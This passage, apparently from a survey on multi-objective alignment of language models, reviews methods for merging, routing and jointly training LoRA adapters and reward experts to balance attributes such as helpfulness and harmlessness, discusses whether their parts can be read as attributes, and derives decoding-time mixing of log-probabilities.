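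Their method, TARA, gives every direction its own coefficient. It trains these coefficients for a chosen set of preference weights, with most emphasis on the task doing worst. One version uses the adapters' own directions. The other, which is more accurate, first computes a shared set by SVD, and it preserved 80.3 per cent of the separate adapters' accuracy on the sentence tasks and 76.3 per cent on the images. AdaMerging, an earlier method that trains coefficients for whole layers, preserved 78.7 and 70.0 per cent. Most of the improvement over a plain sum on the sentence tasks therefore came from training the coefficients at all.

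The "preferences" in TARA are weights on tasks such as recognising traffic signs and house numbers. TARA trains without labels by making the model's predictions more certain. This is reasonable for a classifier, but a confident answer may not be helpful or harmless, so a developer balancing those attributes would have to use reward models instead.

### Choosing and averaging separate adapters

*AdapterSoup* (Chronopoulou, Peters and colleagues, 2023), an early study of averaging adapters for different kinds of text, trained one GPT-2 adapter on each of 21 websites and tested combinations on ten other sites. The adapters were small two-layer networks with 64 hidden units, an older design than LoRA. For each new site, the method grouped sample texts by similarity, chose up to five adapters from the closest training sites, and averaged their parameters.

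Without adapters, GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 27.6 on the new sites (lower is better). The single adapter that the grouping ranked first reduced this to 24.0, and averaging the chosen adapters reduced it to 23.1. Averaging all 21 gave 24.3, so including unrelated adapters made the result worse. Averaging the chosen adapters helped most where the top-ranked adapter was a poor choice. On Yelp reviews, that adapter raised perplexity from 36.2 to 44.3, while the average of several lowered it to 34.8.

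In preliminary experiments, Chronopoulou and colleagues found that averaging adapters worked poorly when they started from different random seeds, even though all of them were added to the same pre-trained model. They give no figures. The new units inside an adapter start at random, so without a shared seed, averaging mixes units that have different functions, as in the earlier example of two networks with swapped neurons. For LoRA, concatenation avoids this problem because it never averages the factors.

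Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied adapter averaging to preferences. They defined three attributes with two opposite settings each:

- **Expertise:** an answer for a primary-school pupil, or one that only a PhD student in the field could follow.
- **Informativeness:** a concise answer, or one with full background.
- **Style:** friendly and funny, or unfriendly.

GPT-4 compared pairs of responses on one setting of an attribute at a time, and a reward model learned from its choices. The researchers then trained six policies with PPO and LoRA, starting from Tulu-7B, a LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions. A user picks one setting for each attribute, and the method averages the three matching policies.

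The main baseline was a single policy trained on all eight combinations of settings. It received the three chosen settings in its prompt and learned from the average of the three rewards. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judged responses to 50 prompts under each combination. The win rates exclude ties.

| Comparison | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups against the prompted policy | 53.0% | 43.8% |
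| Personalized Soups, average against five methods | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted policy, average against five methods | 52.5% | 58.7% |

GPT-4 and the human judges disagree about which method is better. GPT-4 also supplied the training labels, so its verdict partly measures how well each method learned GPT-4's idea of "friendly" or "concise". The human result deserves more trust in that respect, although both results rest on only 50 prompts. Both judges agree that averaging separate adapters works reasonably well for attributes that are mostly compatible, such as simplicity, brevity and friendliness.

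Separate training also made it easy to add attributes. Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. The prompted policy needed complete retraining, while the soup needed only two new adapters. The soup won 59.1 per cent of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. They argue that the amount of prompted training grows exponentially as attributes are added, because it has to cover every combination. Later conditioned policies weaken this argument because they sample preference weights during training instead of covering every combination.

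### Learning the coefficients

Combining separately trained adapters with hand-chosen coefficients can lose much of what they learned. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) concatenate two adapters, freeze them, and train only two coefficients per layer, using one pass through a small sample of both adapters' training data.

The main test, GSM-Hard, contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model has to write a short program that computes the answer, so it needs both mathematics and coding. With Llama-7B as the base, the results were:

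| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Concatenated adapters with learned coefficients | 21.1% |

If each adapter still solves everything the base model solved, the two together solve at most 14.2 + 8.0 − 5.9 = 16.3 per cent of the problems. The merged model must then solve nearly 5 per cent that neither adapter can solve alone. Fixing both coefficients at one half gave worse results.

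Prabhakar and colleagues trained adapters on differently formatted versions of one task and tested them on new formats. Merging worked well for some pairs of formats and failed completely for one. With three formats, every merging method did worse than joint training, in which a single adapter was trained on all the data. Mathematics and coding also support each other, while helpfulness and harmlessness often do not.

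A more serious doubt is whether the gains come from the adapters at all. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) tests methods that learn coefficients for merging adapters that other people have shared online. Merging improved on the base model but did little better than a new adapter trained on the data used to set the coefficients. The choice of adapters hardly mattered, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well. The coefficients are trainable parameters, so fitting them can teach the model something even when the adapters contain nothing useful. Useful transfer did occur when the pool contained highly relevant adapters. A developer who has trained one adapter per attribute has relevant adapters, but should still compare the merge with a new adapter trained on the same data as the coefficients.

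### Routing among adapters

A fixed coefficient treats every prompt and every token alike. HoE, short for hierarchical mixture of experts, instead lets the mixture depend on the text. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, build it in four steps:

1. Take finished models that other training runs have optimised for one attribute each. Compress each model's task vector into a LoRA adapter by SVD.
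2. Merge the uncompressed task vectors for a few intermediate balances, such as 50/50, and compress each merged result into a further adapter.
3. Train routers for selected balances. A router is a small linear layer in each Transformer block that takes the current hidden state, the model's internal representation of the text, and gives every adapter a score. The adapters stay frozen.
4. For a new user, find the experts whose balances are closest to the user's preference weights and combine them in proportion.

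For example, suppose a user wants the balance (0.7, 0.3) and the experts cover (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The method gives the first expert a share of 0.4 and the second a share of 0.6, because 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.7, 0.3). When routers are among the chosen experts, the method uses these shares to combine their scores, and the combined scores become the adapters' mixing coefficients for the current token.

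The routers train with PPO on a different rule from the usual weighted sum. They maximise

the lowest value of λᵢ(Rᵢ − zᵢ) over all attributes i,

where λᵢ is the preference weight, Rᵢ the reward and zᵢ a reference score. With the best achievable scores as the reference, the rule minimises the worst weighted shortfall. It can reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. In the earlier example of policies at (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1), a reference of (9, 9) and equal weights select the balanced policy, since its worst shortfall is 5 and that of the others is 8. In an ablation, the weighted sum often pushed the policy towards the extremes and made training unstable.

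HoE gave better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups in all seven two-attribute comparisons. It beat Rewards-in-Context in five, but Rewards-in-Context was slightly ahead at a few balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that Rewards-in-Context's online training helps when attributes conflict strongly. With three attributes and Llama-3.1-8B, HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 settings, and PAD, which adjusts predictions during generation, ranked slightly higher in the other three. HoE also had the highest average in a test with five attributes.

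Another ablation separates the effects of adapters and routers. Adding one merged adapter to the two single-attribute ones greatly improved the front near that adapter's balance of attributes, but results soon deteriorated further away. Adding only a router helped modestly. Adding one of each produced a nearly complete front, and a second merged adapter helped less than the first. The adapters needed a fairly high rank, about 256, to preserve performance across tasks, though performance on assistant tasks remained stable at 128.

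Li and colleagues describe HoE as requiring no model training, which is true only if suitable single-attribute models already exist. A developer who has only reward models has to train the single-attribute models first.

### Panacea: preference weights as singular values

Separately trained adapters never learn to work together. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, train a single adapter across many balances and put the preference weights inside it. The adapter has the form of an SVD:

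W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ, with Σ = diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, sλ₁, …, sλ_m).

The columns of U and V are directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ set their strength. The first k entries are trainable and represent behaviour that all users share. The other m entries are the preference weights λ₁, …, λ_m, multiplied by a trainable scale s. Each attribute has one direction per parameter matrix, so moving weight from helpfulness to harmlessness weakens the helpfulness direction and strengthens the harmlessness direction.

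The scale s matters because the ordinary singular values were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical preference weights. Each matrix learns its own s. Fixing s in advance gave clearly worse fronts at every value tested.

Each training step draws random preference weights, inserts them into all the matrices, and updates the adapter on the objective weighted using the same weights. The method works with reinforcement learning, DPO or supervised fine-tuning. The table compares the method's hypervolume with that of rewarded soups, and only figures within a row are comparable.

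| Attributes | Training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 2) | Reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 2) | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| The same two and conciseness | Reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Three chat attributes | Supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Five chat attributes | Supervised | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Ten chat attributes | Supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

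The ten attributes included humour, formality, creativity and sycophancy. A twelvefold lead in hypervolume can come from much smaller differences on each attribute, because hypervolume multiplies differences across dimensions. A ten-dimensional box has twelve times the volume of another if each side is about 1.3 times as long. The experiments measured how well the model predicted example responses for each attribute, not whether its own responses were funny or formal.

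Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front if the adapter can represent the best policy for every set of preference weights. They consider this condition easy to satisfy. However, the proof relies mostly on it, and a single direction per attribute in each matrix may not always be enough to meet it.

Later comparisons have been much less favourable. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, Panacea had a lower hypervolume than rewarded soups on all three attribute pairs. Karouzos and Aletras found that their implementation of Panacea hardly improved on the untrained model. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.6850 before training and 0.6906 with Panacea. They used one learning rate and 500 updates for every method, and a run this short may suit some adapter designs better than others.

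### LambdaMix: one adapter per attribute, trained together

LambdaMix is the method behind the jointly trained adapters that earlier sections used for comparison. Karouzos and Aletras give each attribute t a full adapter, and the preference weights serve directly as mixing coefficients:

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r)(λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λ_TB_TA_T).

This is the exact sum of products, without cross terms. As in the parameter variant of CLP, training rewards the mixture itself. Each update takes five steps:

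1. Choose preference weights λ.
2. Mix the adapters with these weights.
3. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the mixed policy.
4. Score every response on all attributes, and standardise each reward within the group, as in GDPO.
5. Combine the standardised rewards with the same λ, and update the adapters.

An adapter therefore learns from responses that it produced together with the others.

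Training cycles through only four sets of attribute weights: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw. All four start at an even split and move towards their final values. Under the published schedule, the two extreme sets put more than 99 per cent of the weight on one attribute after 40 of the 500 updates. From then on, half of the updates train one adapter almost exclusively on its own attribute, much as rewarded soups does. The other half train the adapters to work in combination. The evaluation uses eleven sets, so the policy has to interpolate to most of them.

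### Results on four models

The experiments used Olmo 3 7B and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All four models were tested on helpfulness against harmlessness and on mathematics problems with formatting instructions. The two largest also did the comment rewriting described earlier. The table gives hypervolumes for LambdaMix with and without standardised rewards, and for a version of HoE that routes among two adapters and their merged midpoint.

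| Task | Model | LambdaMix, standardised | LambdaMix, not standardised | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.7030 | 0.7844 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 | 0.7678 | 0.7580 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.8481 | 0.7602 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 | 0.8271 | 0.7657 |
| Mathematics, instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 | 0.5581 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.7372 | 0.5812 |
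| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.7587 | 0.6862 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8978 | 0.8233 |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | 0.4378 | 0.4293 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | 0.4552 | 0.3681 |

On Olmo 3 7B, HoE wins both tasks and has the wider range of control, with average helpfulness varying by 6.1 points compared with 3.7 for LambdaMix. HoE trained on three times as many responses, which may have helped more on Olmo because it had by far the lowest scores before training. On the Qwen models, LambdaMix leads clearly on the first two tasks.

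Standardising the rewards consistently improved results for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it helped only two of the four models in mathematics and neither of the two models in the rewriting task. The rewards for mathematics and rewriting already lie between 0 and 1, so standardising has less to correct and may instead shift the balance between them. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, standardised LambdaMix scored lower than a plain average of two separately trained adapters, which reached 0.4193. That test had only 111 comments, so a few different verdicts could change the order of the closest methods.

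### Why both the mixture and the reward must vary

To find out which part of the training matters, Karouzos and Aletras repeated the training on Qwen3.5-9B with the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at an even split. They kept the architecture, starting parameters, data and amount of training the same. The last two columns show how much the average scores changed as the mixture went from one extreme to the other.

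| Adapter mixture in training | Reward weights in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | Vary | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Varies | Even | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Even | Vary | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Even | Even | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only the reward weights or only the adapter mixture gives almost no control. If the reward weights stay even, every mixture learns the same compromise. If the mixture stays even, the policy gets no information about the current reward weights, and both adapters learn much the same thing, so replacing one with the other changes little. The same pattern appeared on the other two tasks. In mathematics, accuracy varied by 0.287 with the full method and by at most 0.050 with either part fixed.

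The version in the last row learned only one balance, yet its hypervolume of 0.8203 is well above the 0.7409 that five GDPO specialists reached on the same model. Each specialist had one adapter of rank 8, while this version had two. More than half of LambdaMix's advantage over the specialists may therefore come from the larger adapter rather than from training under changing preferences. A comparison with specialists of rank 16 would test this. The wide range of control more clearly comes from varying both parts, since only the version that did so achieved it.

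All of these experiments balance two attributes, and Karouzos and Aletras leave larger numbers to future work. The possible balances between two attributes lie on a single line, so training can include both ends and the middle. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, not counting larger combinations, so training on four sets of weights would leave most combinations untrained. Adding an attribute would probably also require retraining the existing adapters, because they have to learn to work with the new one.

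## Whether the parts of a composed model can be read as attributes

When a developer trains an adapter on humour ratings, the adapter and the coefficient that multiplies it both get the label "humour". The label comes from the training data, and it describes the coefficient's effect only if raising the coefficient makes responses funnier and changes little else. LambdaMix's wide range of control shows that its coefficients strongly affect the scores, but not that each coefficient affects only one attribute.

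### Tests for a readable part

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, set out a series of checks for the parts of a reward model, which also make sense for adapters:

- Coherence: the inputs that activate a part have something in common that a person can describe.
- Correspondence: the part does better than the other parts on inputs that fit the description.
- Intervention: changing the part's coefficient changes the output as the description predicts.
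- Recombination: new coefficients for the same parts can serve preferences that were not in the training data.

Passing one check does not guarantee passing the next. For example, a router might show coherence without correspondence by sorting prompts into cooking and law but sending them to two experts that behave identically.

An intervention should also be selective, and testing this requires measuring the attributes it was not supposed to change. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, each expert trained on unfiltered data improved on its own attribute and lost almost as much on the other. Each expert's label correctly names what improved, but a user who relied on it would miss the loss.

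### A dial for one personality trait

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, control the strength of Myers-Briggs personality traits, such as Feeling as opposed to Thinking. They fine-tune Qwen3-14B on answers that display one trait and save the LoRA adapter after every update. They score each saved version from 0 to 100 per cent with a 50-item questionnaire and keep ten stable adapters with evenly spaced scores. A small network takes a target score, say 70 per cent, and outputs coefficients for mixing the ten adapters. They train this network by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the mixture's questionnaire score is to the target.

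Across the eight traits, the result missed the target by 6.79 percentage points on average, and targets and results correlated at 0.88. Using the single checkpoint closest to the target gave an error of 10.18 points and a correlation of 0.69. Stating the percentage in the prompt gave an error of at least 23 points on the same model.

The mixing coefficients themselves cannot be read as attribute levels. In an ablation, Chen and Pan replaced the network with linear interpolation between the two nearest adapters, and the error rose from 4.95 to 10.02 points. An equal mixture of 60 and 80 per cent adapters therefore need not behave like a 70 per cent adapter. A user can read the target, however, and Fusian passes the intervention test for that number. The evidence comes mostly from the same questionnaire that supplied the training reward, although sample replies to a distressed user also shift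 from analysis to sympathy as Feeling increases.

Fusian controls one trait at a time, so it does not attempt recombination. Chen and Pan also don't report whether increasing Feeling changes Extraversion or the quality of the advice, so selectivity remains untested.

### Gates and sparse mixtures

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, train eight LoRA modules together with a gate. The gate sets the modules' coefficients according to which of six kinds of control the prompt calls for: sentiment, topic, both of these, length, required keywords or the absence of toxic language. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the responses met 82.8 per cent of requests on average, compared with 81.2 per cent when each kind of control had its own separately trained module. For sentiment and topic together, the figures were 77.2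 and 74.2 per cent.

The gate's coefficients differ visibly between the six kinds of control, and Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the modules have specialised. This suggests that the modules are coherent, but they did not describe what any single module does, or change a coefficient and measure the effect. The gate also receives only the kind of control, not the value requested. Prompts for joyful and angry text therefore get the same eight coefficients, so no coefficient can mean "joyful". The separately trained modules were easier to label but did slightly worse.

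A mixture with few parts should be easier to inspect. Jin, Shu and colleagues, in *Beyond Adapter Retrieval*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, select adapters from a library for a dataset that has no adapter of its own. They represent each dataset by a vector z, the average of the base model's internal representations of its examples. For the new dataset they find the coefficients that minimise

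‖z − Σ wᵢzᵢ‖² + λ Σ |wᵢ|, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1,

and mix the adapters in the same proportions. Because the coefficients sum to one, Σ |wᵢ| is always 1 plus twice the total size of the negative ones. The penalty therefore acts only on negative coefficients, and a mixture of many positive ones costs nothing extra.

In one test, the method combined adapters from five collections of prostate scans to outline the prostate in a sixth. The coefficients were 0.99, 0.47, 0.06, −0.03 and −0.49. The outlines scored 79.1 per cent for overlap, compared with 64.6 per cent for a plain average. A reader can trace which collections contributed, but this rules none out because all five did. It is also hard to say what subtracting about half of one collection's adapter means.

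For summaries of abdominal CT reports, the coefficients look more sensible, at 0.82 for head CT, 0.18 for MR and 0 for X-ray. But near-equal coefficients produced summaries of almost the same quality (0.1374 against 0.1379 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text), so we can't conclude from this that the coefficients identify what mattered. The method passes a version of the recombination test because it can be applied to new datasets without further training. However, its parts are medical datasets and image styles, and Jin and colleagues did not test the effect of changing one coefficient at a time.

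### Reading an adapter without running it

If an adapter's weights revealed its attributes, a developer could check its label before using it. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict an adapter's attributes from its weights. Different pairs of LoRA factors can have the same product, so they first convert each product to a standard form by singular value decomposition, then feed the resulting directions and singular values to a Transformer. Without this conversion, performance fell nearly to that of networks given the raw factors.

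The measure is the probability that the classifier ranks a random adapter with an attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The figure was 89.6 per cent for image-model adapters trained on photographs of faces with particular features, 73.7 per cent for adapters trained on bird species, and only 61.3 per cent for language adapters trained on texts expressing particular emotions. The method was much better at predicting how accurately a language adapter would answer science questions, with an average error of 0.32 points.

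W2T therefore offers partial evidence for coherence, which is weakest for the kind of adapter that matters most here. Its labels also come from the training data, so a classifier may correctly detect "amusement" in an adapter that has learned several other habits from the same texts. Han and colleagues did not study merged adapters or change anything inside an adapter.

### Switching on two attributes at once

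Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, directly measured how the presence of a module for one attribute affects another attribute. QLoRA is LoRA training on a base model stored at reduced numerical precision. The researchers trained modules for sentiment and for topic, then combined them by adding or averaging their outputs, or by averaging their weights.

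A LoRA module is linear, so adding or averaging module outputs is the same as adding or averaging the products BA. Averaging weights can give a different result from averaging outputs only if it averages B and A separately, which introduces the cross terms discussed earlier. Adding two modules applies each at full strength, while averaging them halves both.

Adding modules worked well when they shared an attribute. Adding three sentiment modules from different review datasets improved control by an average of 2 percentage points over the specialised module for each dataset. Adding modules for different attributes worked much less well. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B produced text with the requested sentiment, topic or both, starting from 35 short openings such as those used in academic writing.

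| Modules attached | Sentiment | Topic | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Sentiment | 89.5% | 49.1% | 37.5% |
| Topic | 52.1% | 66.5% | 35.1% |
| Both, outputs added | 75.6% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Both, outputs averaged | 73.8% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Both, weights averaged | 73.5% | 70.1% | 38.0% |

Each module passes a coarse intervention test, since attaching it improves the attribute it was trained for. The topic module is not selective, because it reduces control of sentiment to little better than chance, and the same happened on the other two base models. Recombination gives mixed results. Averaging the modules' outputs helps with these openings, but adding them does worse than using the sentiment module alone. Over all the test prompts, adding both modules met both requests 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent for the sentiment module alone.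 Lorandi and Belz tested modules only at fixed strengths, so the experiment does not show whether changing a coefficient gradually has gradual effects.

### Reward models with named attributes

A reward model is easier to separate into attributes, because its parts only have to score a response. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which adds to a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model a linear layer that predicts 19 separate scores. A gating network then weights the scores according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

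ArmoRM's parts have names because its developers trained them on labelled scores, but the score for one attribute may still depend on the others. *reward-lens* (2026) measures the network depth at which the difference between two responses reaches half its final size. In a reward model with a single score, this halfway point was consistently about 90 per cent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it came earlier on average and varied far more between pairs. This fits a design with several gated objectives but does not test what each objective measures.

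In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate each attribute in the training data. They chose 19 attributes, including humour, politeness, empathy and values such as tradition and security. They used a large language model to rewrite comments at different levels of one attribute, aiming to keep the rest unchanged, and trained a small model for each attribute to rank the versions. They then trained another model to learn how much weight 45 Reddit communities give to each attribute when they vote on comments.

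PrefPalette predicted the more popular of two comments in 84.9 per cent of cases, against 83.7 per cent for the best earlier method. Its weights look plausible. Verbosity matters most in a forum for historians, for example, and sarcasm in one for stories of malicious compliance. But actual votes give the weights only weak support. The correlation between verbosity and votes was 0.12 among the historians and −0.06 in a forum for animated images, where the model gave verbosity less importance. People did not directly validate the 19 attributes. PrefPalette phases out the attribute models during training so that the finished system can run without them. A user can inspect the weights as an account of what the system learned, but cannot increase them in the finished version.

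### Training reward experts to separate

Wang and colleagues look for structure without any attribute labels. They start with a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model and add K experts, each a single linear layer that scores a response. A router reads the prompt x and gives expert k a coefficient πₖ(x), with the coefficients summing to one. The reward is

r(x, y) = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x)r_K(x, y).

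The usual training on preference pairs leaves the experts entangled: the router gives them all nearly equal coefficients, and their scores are similar. Wang and colleagues keep this architecture and add three regularisers, which are extra terms in the training loss:

- Local sparsity lowers the entropy of the coefficients for each prompt, so that most of the weight goes to a few experts.
- Global balance raises the entropy of the average coefficients over a batch, so that the router does not send every prompt to the same expert.
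- Expert diversity lowers the squared correlation between the experts' score differences on preference pairs, so that experts do not all prefer the same responses.

With two experts and two prompts, coefficients of (0.9, 0.1) for one prompt and (0.1, 0.9) for the other satisfy both routing terms, sparsity and balance, fairly well. Coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) for both prompts lack sparsity, and (0.9, 0.1) for both lack balance.

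In a controlled test, the researchers trained five experts on Reddit answers from four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models did not see the category labels. The researchers then named each expert after the most common category among the 50 validation prompts that gave it the highest coefficients. Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to its named category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy in that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts in the same category. MiCRo, one of the two comparison methods, encourages even routing.

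| Measure | Conventional experts | MiCRo | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories found | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation, in points | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |
| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

The sparse experts pass the tests of coherence and correspondence but lose 2 to 3 points of accuracy, which puts them slightly below a model with one score (70.7 per cent). Wang and colleagues trace most of the loss to routing, since academic and professional questions often did not go mainly to the expert that handled them best. Their detailed results for one run also show a limit of the labels, because the expert named "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions as well as on fiction.

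Purity alone is not enough, as an ablation shows. With all three terms, a single run had a purity of 85.6 per cent and a specialisation of 5.77 points. Without the diversity term, routing was still sparse and balanced, but purity fell to 43.2 per cent and specialisation to 0.06 points. In another setting, purity reached 92.0 per cent, but the router had nearly collapsed onto one expert and specialisation was only 1.35 points.

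### Steering and recombining the experts

Wang and colleagues tested intervention on a dataset in which the better of two responses depends on the attribute. For example, one response may be clearer and the other more creative. They trained ten experts with the attribute stated in the prompt, then removed that statement and raised the coefficient of the expert most associated with the attribute. At full weight, this corrected more than 60 per cent of the choices that the model got wrong without the expert. Averaged over four strengths, the correction rate was 4.2 percentage points higher than for the strongest alternative.

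Raising randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so part of the effect comes simply from the experts being different. Raising the expert associated with the target attribute changed more. The intervention rarely made correct choices wrong, but the researchers checked this only on pairs judged by the target attribute. They tested 17 attributes with ten experts, so some attributes must have shared an expert, and raising it for one would also raise it for the other. The experiment supports the claim that steering is predictable, but leaves open whether steering one attribute has side effects on others.

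The researchers then trained 20 experts on a large mixed preference dataset. A language model described each expert from the prompts that activated it most, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". On their own prompts, these experts beat the average expert by 15.1 points, compared with 0.1 for conventional experts, and overall accuracy was only about one point lower. Some descriptions were redundant, with several experts for advice and several for harmful requests. One description, about software engineering, correlated negatively with the prompts its expert actually received. Five human judges found the sparse experts' prompts the most coherent, but the advantage in description quality was not statistically significant.

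To test recombination, Wang and colleagues froze the 20 experts and retrained only the router on 50 examples of a new preference. They did this for seven attributes, including humour, scientific rigour and factual accuracy. Average accuracy rose by 25.81 points with sparse experts and by 9.57 with conventional ones. For humour, it rose from 29.8 to 80.6 per cent. Even five examples improved accuracy by about 14 points. ArmoRM, whose parts have attribute names, gained only 0.63 points from the same 50 examples, so named parts do not necessarily recombine well.

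The table shows accuracy after adaptation, with the gain in brackets, for other combinations of base model and training data.

| Base model and training data | Conventional experts | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, mixed preferences | 53.5% (+9.6) | 72.1% (+25.8) |
| Qwen 8B, mixed preferences | 65.9% (+21.5) | 80.2% (+36.1) |
| Llama 3B, LMArena votes | 78.7% (+16.4) | 79.2% (+21.8) |

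The sparse experts gain most in every row, but they end up barely ahead on LMArena, a collection of users' votes on chatbot answers. An ensemble of 20 ordinary reward models did slightly better there, at 80.0 per cent, so good personalisation does not always require sparse experts.

These experts are also not attributes in the way that humour or brevity are. The router's only input is the prompt, so the experts are described by kinds of request. When the researchers adapted the model to factual accuracy, the largest increase went to the expert for summarising and extracting information, and when they adapted it to innovativeness, it went to the expert for questions with absurd premises. A developer can see which experts the new preference draws on but has to guess why.

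### When attributes are correlated

The main objection to reading coefficients as attributes is that training on one attribute also changes attributes that tend to occur with it. Funny replies tend to be short and informal, so an adapter trained on humour ratings will probably also learn brevity and informality. Such effects can be large even between attributes that seem unrelated, as when the topic module weakened sentiment control.

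The reply is that developers can train the parts to be separate, and the results from the sparse experts support this. With the same architecture and data, the experts specialised when training included the diversity term and were interchangeable when it didn't. PrefPalette addresses the problem earlier, by rewriting comments to vary one attribute at a time. But the rewriting model may not manage this, because a more polite version of a comment is usually longer. If the politeness model learns from the extra length, the correlation returns. Even when the parts have low correlation, they don't necessarily match the attributes people have in mind. For example, some experts specialised in kinds of request instead.

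Keeping experts distinct can also conflict with balancing attributes well in the merged model. Xu and colleagues' filtered training data produced a better merged model but made the experts harder to tell apart. Their harmlessness expert even improved more in helpfulness than in harmlessness over the base model, so its label described its effects poorly. Where some overlap is unavoidable, a developer could at least publish each coefficient's measured side effects next to its name.

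### From reward heads to policy adapters

The strongest evidence that the parts of a composed model can be read as attributes comes from reward heads, and it does not automatically apply to policies. In the model of Wang and colleagues, every expert takes the same frozen representation as input and the reward is an exact weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so one can calculate how much each expert contributed to a score. A policy adapter changes the representations in many layers. Later layers process the combined changes nonlinearly, and each generated token affects the next, so the effect of one adapter's coefficient can depend on all the others.

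Wang and colleagues trained policies on their adapted reward models. A language-model judge rated the outputs more creative than those of a policy trained on the unadapted reward in 53.0 per cent of cases, and less creative in 45.5 per cent. With 200 test prompts, a lead this small could be due to chance. The experiment also concerns only the reward signal, because the policies had no separate parts to inspect.

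A comparable test for adapters would change one coefficient in small steps, hold the others fixed, and score every attribute with judges not used in training. Chen and Pan vary the strength of a trait but measure only that trait. Lorandi and Belz measure a second attribute but do not vary the strength of each module.

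## Combining predictions while the model generates text

At the last integration point, the developer keeps the models separate and combines only their probabilities for the next token. The balance between them can change with every response, and anyone can see how much each model contributed to a token.

### Why log-probabilities add up

Training with a KL penalty has a known solution. The policy that maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

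π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that expert πᵢ is the solution for reward rᵢ. Taking logarithms and rearranging recovers the reward from the expert:

rᵢ(x, y) = β log[πᵢ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Zᵢ(x).

A user with preference weights wᵢ wants the best policy for w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. Substituting these expressions into the solution makes the reference model cancel, because the weights sum to one, and leaves

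log π_w(y | x) = w₁ log π₁(y | x) + … + wₙ log πₙ(y | x) + constant.

The experts are therefore enough to produce any balance of the attributes, without further training or access to the reward models. The mixing coefficients equal the preference weights if all the experts started from the same model and were trained with the same β. An expert trained with half the β has moved twice as far from the starting model for each point of reward, so its attribute would get twice the intended weight.

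In practice, the developer applies the formula to one token at a time. Suppose the answer about the wasp nest so far reads "The best thing to do is", and only three tokens can follow. The probabilities below are invented examples of what a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert might assign to each token.

| Next token | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Probabilities averaged equally | Log-probabilities mixed 50/50 | Log-probabilities mixed 90/10 |
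|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spray" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| "call" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| "wait" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

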